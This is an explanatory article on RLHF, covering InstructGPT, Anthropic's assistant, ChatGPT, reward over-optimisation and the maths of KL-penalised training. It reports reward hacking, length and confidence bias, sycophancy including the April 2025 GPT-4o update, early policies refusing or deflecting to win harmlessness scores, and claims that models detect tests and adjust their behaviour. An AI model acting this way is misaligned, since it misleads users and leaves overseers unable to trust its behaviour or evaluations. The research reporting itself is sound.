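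Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two instruction collections built from existing datasets. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

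On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But when told to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. It also explained how to steal from a grocery store. The researchers had labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

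Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelling instructions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to give hedging higher scores in general.

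SFT and PPO for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Mixing pretraining back in

PPO made the models worse on several public benchmarks. OpenAI called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

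Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and $c$ is a weight, set to 27.8. The new term is the ordinary training objective of a base model. At each step, the program adds the gradient for predicting these passages to the PPO gradient, so the third stage of InstructGPT is partly supervised learning. This stage used eight passages for every response, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this combined objective.

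The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension. The prompt included worked examples in every row except the last.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
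| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The mix reversed all of the loss on SQuAD and HellaSwag and most of it on translation and on DROP with examples. It hardly helped on DROP without examples, where most of the loss had already appeared after SFT, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the losses.

The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Even a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect abilities that those prompts seldom require. The pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

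Mixing in pretraining data hardly changed labellers' preferences, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the benchmark's standard prompt, the share of responses that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69% for the largest model and from 52% to 29% for the smallest. The researchers warned that pretraining data can also bring back unwanted behaviour found in that data, and suggested filtering out toxic text first.

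### Anthropic's assistant without demonstrations

A month after the InstructGPT paper, researchers at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which described an assistant trained without SFT on labellers' demonstrations. They started with a 52-billion-parameter language model and used context distillation, a technique from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A base model behaves more like an assistant if its prompt begins with sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Context distillation trains the model to give the same token probabilities without those conversations as with them. Bai and colleagues considered this much closer to prompting than to supervised training.

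Crowdworkers then chatted with the model and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the worse response. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with each other or with the researchers. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, below the 77% that OpenAI had reached on summaries by supervising its workers closely.

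| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The last row comes from about five weeks in which the researchers repeatedly had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, added the comparisons to the dataset, and trained new reward models and policies. They called this "online" training, although they trained new models each round instead of continuing with the old ones. They wanted comparisons between good responses, which the distilled model seldom produced.

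To check whether fresher data caused the improvement, they trained two policies with identical settings on helpfulness datasets of equal size. One dataset came only from the distilled model, and the other drew equally on all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This experiment was better controlled than the 2019 comparison of online and advance labelling. However, a third of the second dataset came from best-of-n sampling, so it does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates.

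PPO used the reward model's score at the end of each response, as at OpenAI, but the KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another is predicted to be preferred 52.5% of the time. With InstructGPT's coefficient, a divergence of 100 would give a penalty of 2, equivalent to a preference of 88%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also saw "no good reason" to use the Bradley–Terry score itself as the reward, since a reward that penalised bad responses more heavily might prevent more of the worst behaviour. They kept the score for simplicity because earlier work had used it.

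The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting easily got a high harmlessness score. The data contained few examples of better responses because workers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful one. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic again used human comparisons to train helpful models, then used AI feedback to make them harmless.

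Anthropic's larger models showed almost no alignment tax, although their training included no pretraining mix. RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models, but it raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, and left them about the same when it did. The contrast with InstructGPT may be partly due to the choice of benchmarks, since OpenAI's largest losses were on tasks where the model had to write an answer, while many of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. But the benchmarks cannot explain the whole contrast, because both groups used HellaSwag, where PPO without the mix left OpenAI's largest model below GPT-3. The models also differed in their starting points, prompts and KL penalties, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

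### ChatGPT

Anthropic showed that a useful assistant did not require SFT on human demonstrations, but OpenAI's three stages became the standard description of RLHF. For example, *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, credits Ouyang and colleagues with formally outlining "the RLHF algorithm" and lists its components as SFT, a reward model and PPO.

ChatGPT made this sequence famous. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. For SFT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions while composing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue form and combined it with these conversations.

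For the reward model, OpenAI collected conversations between trainers and the chatbot and had two or more responses ranked by quality. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model had been single requests from customers, whereas these comparisons came from continuing conversations. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give the dataset sizes or KL coefficient, or say whether it had kept the pretraining mix.

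## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

A few errors in a reward model can do little harm when it only ranks existing responses. But PPO can train the policy to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and errors become more frequent as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared. This leads to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. The endless rallies in Pong were an early example.

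### Summaries past their best

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

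One heavily optimised policy, at a KL divergence of 250, began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of complaints and a plea. Its summaries of other posts used the same odd phrases and often ended with "pls halp", though they still gave the rough gist. The final reward models had a related weakness. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to a human summary usually raised the score it got from the smaller model.

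The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs written by the SFT model, but on 62% of pairs written by the RLHF policy. Labellers also agreed with one another less often on the RLHF policy's pairs (60%, compared with 71%), so part of the drop probably came from those pairs being harder to judge.

### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

Collecting enough human judgements to trace this rise and fall in detail would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored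 the policy's responses with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

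$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the weight on the divergence penalty, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and moves it to a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

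Larger reward models made the gold reward peak higher, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

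PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, so divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. At equal learned reward the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the relation between learned reward and quality weakens. Random errors in the reward model would not normally cause a decline. If the errors and the true reward both follow bell curves with equal spread, true quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the learned reward. The experiment leaves out labelling mistakes because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas human labellers can prefer the wrong response.

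### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that the learned reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Near the starting policy, a small change in the probabilities changes the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. The three-response example follows the same pattern. Its optimal policies for $\beta=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and no penalty gain 0.56, 1.09 and 1.50 in reward, and the square roots of their divergences are 0.55, 1.03 and 1.52.

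A steadily rising learned reward therefore does not show when true quality has peaked. To look for signs of a peak, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. This test costs less than collecting new human judgements, but it misses any error that both halves of the data share.

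### Length and confidence

Length is the easiest feature to exploit. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length.

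| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On these win rates, the learned reward was no better than a formula that ignored the response's content. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured longer responses. But such a bias cannot fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than those of the policy trained for length. The length reward also did worse on both datasets without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so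 the policy had to add description to make its responses longer.

Longer answers are often more informative, so labellers may be right to prefer them on average. The reward model learns the correlation between length and preference, and the policy then writes longer answers whether or not the extra text adds information.

Reward models can also favour confident errors. In a test by Bai and colleagues, one reply to a question about US presidential elections admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but got the number of electors and the winning threshold wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. Researchers wrote both replies, so the test shows that a policy could exploit this error but not that one had found it. Not all reward models favour confidence. InstructGPT's appeared to reward hedging after its labellers were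 told to do so.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, can instead arise because the reward model learned to favour agreement from the preferences of the people who trained it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

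Optimisation then enlarges the bias. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The closed-form optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight on the penalty. The model then agrees 41% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time if $\beta=0.1$.

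Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

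Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's users judge responses to their own prompts when they rate its answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

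OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

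Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse a preference. In an invented example, an honest correction scores 1 point higher than flattery on the primary signal, and flattery scores 2 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery leads by 0.2, and training pushes the policy toward flattery. OpenAI did not give its actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

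The checks before release shared the reward's weakness, because a test of whether users like a model can't easily detect that it has learned to please them too much. The usual automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. It later added sycophancy evaluations and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good.

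### How far the remedies work

The Atari and Anthropic experiments had already given evidence that fresh comparisons of the policy's current responses help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing a training run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen.

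Simply collecting more comparisons in advance brings sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support at a KL divergence of $K$. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the achievable gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula closely fitted the peak rewards. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing samples rather than training policies, and they used no human labels. They left comparisons chosen during training to future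 work, so the limit does not show that fresh comparisons would be equally inefficient.

Another remedy is an ensemble of reward models, which Christiano and colleagues had already used in 2017. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If all the models learn from labellers who favour agreement, they will share that bias.

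Stopping early works if the developers know when to stop, which requires human judgements or a separate reward model. A KL penalty may do little more than early stopping does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty and got much shorter answers on WebGPT, but the resulting policies lost to those from standard PPO on all three datasets.

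*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty is also weak against rare but enormous errors in the reward. It considers errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not vanishingly rare. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1,000 points. A policy that gives that response 1% of the time gains 10 points of expected reward for a divergence of less than 0.1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty, which is far larger for such a response because it grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

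Other penalties target a known bias, such as length. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, PPO no longer improved the reward on two of their three datasets. Later methods correct the reward model instead. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features did better than an ordinary one with a length penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates how the reward varies with length, without assuming a linear relationship, and improved benchmark results with best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization.

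Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, this penalty is 0.5, the whole gap in reward. They did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Applying the penalty requires a program that detects agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too.

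When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the learned reward. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, because policies tend to exploit reward models.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had begun the 2017 project at OpenAI and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

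*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders and fixes for exploited rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

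The scaling experiments do not test deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to carry out. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A policy can drift into long or flattering answers without recognising that it is being graded. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, new comparisons would also help less, because labellers would see nothing to correct.

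## What the combined pipeline is optimising

SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrators, giving each response as often as they would. Reinforcement learning trains it to write whatever scores highest, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. No single quantity improves through all the stages. Researchers disagree about what the whole procedure does, and even whether it counts as reinforcement learning.

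### Different targets for the same three responses

In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and demonstrators write B and C equally often. The table shows the policy that each kind of training would reach if it succeeded completely.

| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Imitation only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
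| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Penalised reward from the base model, $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Penalised reward from the imitating model, $\beta=1$ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.73 |

An imitator writes B half the time but a reward maximiser never does, so the two objectives conflict. In the last row, which follows the order used for InstructGPT, SFT eliminates A before reinforcement learning shifts probability from B to C. With the same penalty but no SFT, the policy gives the worst response 28% of the time.

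The last row combines the demonstrators' and the labellers' judgements in a simple way. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability after SFT by $e^{r/\beta}$. On the Bradley–Terry scale, $e^r$ is the response's strength $u$, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;u(x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the policy chooses C over B 73% of the time, which is also how often labellers prefer C to B. The two figures match because SFT made B and C equally likely. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the labellers' preference. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy chooses C over B 88% of the time, and InstructGPT's value of 0.02 would raise every strength to the 50th power, making C about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely as B.

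At such settings the target is almost the same as with no penalty. A run of a few thousand gradient steps is unlikely to reach it, so the resulting policy also depends on when the developers stop training. Mixing in pretraining data, as InstructGPT does, changes the target again.

### Forward and reverse KL

SFT and penalised reinforcement learning both move the policy $\pi$ towards a target distribution, but they minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, where $q$ is the demonstrators' distribution. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for that reward, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. The KL penalty in the reward is a different quantity, which measures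 how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

Suppose a question has two good answers and a third that muddles them together. The target gives each good answer a probability of 0.495 and the muddled one 0.01. A very limited model can represent only the two policies in this table.

| Policy | First good answer | Muddle | Second good answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
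| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly one answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even spread, even though this policy gives the muddle a third of the time. This is because forward KL heavily penalises a policy that rarely gives a common answer. Reverse KL favours the policy that nearly always gives one good answer. Researchers therefore often describe forward KL as "mass covering" and reverse KL as "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

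GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that this rule depends on the model being too limited to match the target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, the two directions of the divergence gave the expected results. When they fitted a flexible distribution, both directions came close to the whole target. They count large language models as flexible, so they think the target, rather than the direction of the divergence, explains why reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied.

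*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning uses reverse KL because estimating it requires samples only from the policy. Forward KL requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. SFT avoids this difficulty because people write the samples. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some methods approximate forward KL by generating many responses, keeping the high-scoring ones and fine-tuning on them.

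### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They began with the collapse in the "reward only" row of the first table, which neither better exploration nor a perfectly accurate reward would prevent.

This is correct when a prompt has a single highest-scoring response. If several tie, maximising reward does not favour any particular mixture of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that developers have to tune. Collapse can be harmful even when the user wants only one answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model's single most probable output is often poor, and that methods using the whole distribution can do much better,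 for example by taking the most common of several answers.

They then interpreted the penalised optimum as the result of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ represents the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two possibilities by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. In the example, the prior odds of C against B are 1 to 3. With $\beta=1$, the reward multiplies them by 2.72, giving 0.91 to 1, which matches the table's probabilities of 0.34 for C and 0.38 for B. Variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, minimises the reverse KL to it.

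The mathematics is exact, but the "evidence" partly depends on developers' choices. They exponentiate the reward because it is a convenient way to turn scores into probabilities, and they set $\beta$ by trial. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Compared with a value of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.02 counts the evidence 50 times, and someone who counted one survey that often would become far too confident in its result.

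Korbak and colleagues thought the Bayesian form explained why penalised training preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. But this protection can be very weak. GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly concludes that the penalised optimum can put nearly all the probability on one strategy for solving a problem.

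If two responses have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the penalty. A correct solution that starts out 15 times as likely as another correct solution remains 15 times as likely. When rewards differ, two responses become equally likely at

$$\beta=\frac{r_2-r_1}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

When training starts from the base model, this value is 0.91 for B and C. Above it, the policy gives B more often because B was initially more likely, and below it, the policy gives C more often because C has a higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues used this relation to adjust the rewards so that all responses above a quality threshold become equally likely. This improved both quality and variety in their tests on language models and models that generate molecules.

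The penalty also determines how much a model improves on questions with checkable answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that reinforcement learning converges to the penalised optimum on its training prompts. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that is right 10% of the time before training ends up right 23% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.96% with $\beta=0.1$.

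### Does the divergence deserve the credit?

Korbak and colleagues concluded from the Bayesian reading that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises a reward. In support, they observed that reinforcement learning without the penalty ruins language models, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. One example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward divergence from a chosen target and had performed comparably to penalised reinforcement learning.

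The first observation is too general. Gao and colleagues ran PPO mostly without a KL penalty, and their gold reward rose before it fell. *RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the penalty had little effect on performance when models were trained for reasoning. Policies can therefore improve without the penalty if the reward is reliable or training stops early enough. The second observation shows that other methods can also produce a good policy, but it does not show that reinforcement learning contributes nothing.

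The Bayesian derivation also defines a target without giving a way to reach it. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, noted that developers following the Bayesian account still had to use policy gradients, because derivatives cannot pass back through sampled tokens. They replaced PPO with a supervised method that samples a batch of responses (for example, 16), keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and takes an SFT step on it with a KL penalty. Across a range of training settings with 7-billion-parameter models, reward rose in 85% of runs with their method and 15% of those with PPO. When GPT-4 helped evaluate the results, the two methods performed about equally well. The comparison is weak because the PPO implementation failed so often, but the experiment shows that a reward model can be useful without a policy gradient algorithm.

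In a later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) described RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution. He also found that variance-reduction techniques from reinforcement learning made the gradient estimates in the more general approach less noisy.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their 2022 account was preliminary. They did not explain why reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence, and they gave little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. They also took the reward model as given, although labellers may be unrepresentative and a policy can exploit the model's errors. Even a perfect approximation to the posterior would reproduce those errors. But they distinguished having the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, as Leike and colleagues had already done for reward modelling.

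### One choice or many

The Bayesian reading treats a whole response as a single choice, as in a bandit problem. Samineni and colleagues argue that the usual training set-up also amounts to a bandit problem, even when the algorithm works token by token. Writing a token only adds it to the text, the reward comes at the end, and some popular algorithms give every token equal credit for the reward.

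Samineni and colleagues worked this out for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question. To calculate each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Apart from clipping and the KL penalty, each update is SFT on the model's own responses, with a positive weight for correct ones and a negative weight for wrong ones. On benchmarks that included two tests of arithmetic, they found that supervised training of this kind performed about as well as GRPO.

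Equal credit may also make responses longer. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a wrong 100-token answer. Samineni and colleagues consider this the main reason responses grow longer during training, whereas DeepSeek's researchers had attributed the growth to the model learning to reflect and check its work.

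Their analysis describes GRPO well, but equal credit does not distinguish language models from established reinforcement learning. When AlphaGo's policy network learned by self-play, every move in a game also got the same credit, based on the final result. A clearer difference is that AlphaGo had an opponent whose replies it could not control.

Even with a single reward, the model has to choose each token before it writes the next, so the best first token depends on what is likely to follow. Suppose the reference model starts a response with P or Q equally often. After Q, the reward is always 1. After P, the reward is 2 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy weights each first token by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's continuations. With $\beta=1$, these averages are 1.64 for P and 2.72 for Q, so the policy starts with P 38% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$,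 they are 299 and 55, and it starts with P 85% of the time. Starting with P becomes worthwhile because the policy also becomes much more likely to follow it with a continuation that earns 2.

A response is therefore rewarded as a single choice, even though the model has to learn to make a sequence of dependent choices to write it. The bandit comparison fails altogether when a model converses with a user or operates software during an episode, because the text then includes replies that the model did not write but that its actions influence.

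### Karpathy's complaint

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had a different objection to calling RLHF reinforcement learning. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, posted in August 2024, he imagined training AlphaGo with human feedback. Labellers would see two board positions and pick the one they liked better. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and the policy would learn to reach positions that people liked.

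Karpathy expected this to fail because a position that looks good may not lead to a win, and because the policy would soon find bad positions that the reward model overrated. He saw the same weaknesses in language models, whose reward models he called a "vibe check". He thought developers could run RLHF for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the policy started to exploit the reward model. He still found the method useful, mainly because an ordinary labeller can pick the best of several poems about paperclips more easily than write a good one.

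Karpathy's complaint concerns the source of the reward rather than the algorithm, since AlphaGo and InstructGPT both used policy gradients. He wanted a reward reliable enough to maximise for a long time, as in Go. Korbak and colleagues had almost the opposite concern. They objected to maximising even a perfect reward if the policy loses its range of responses.

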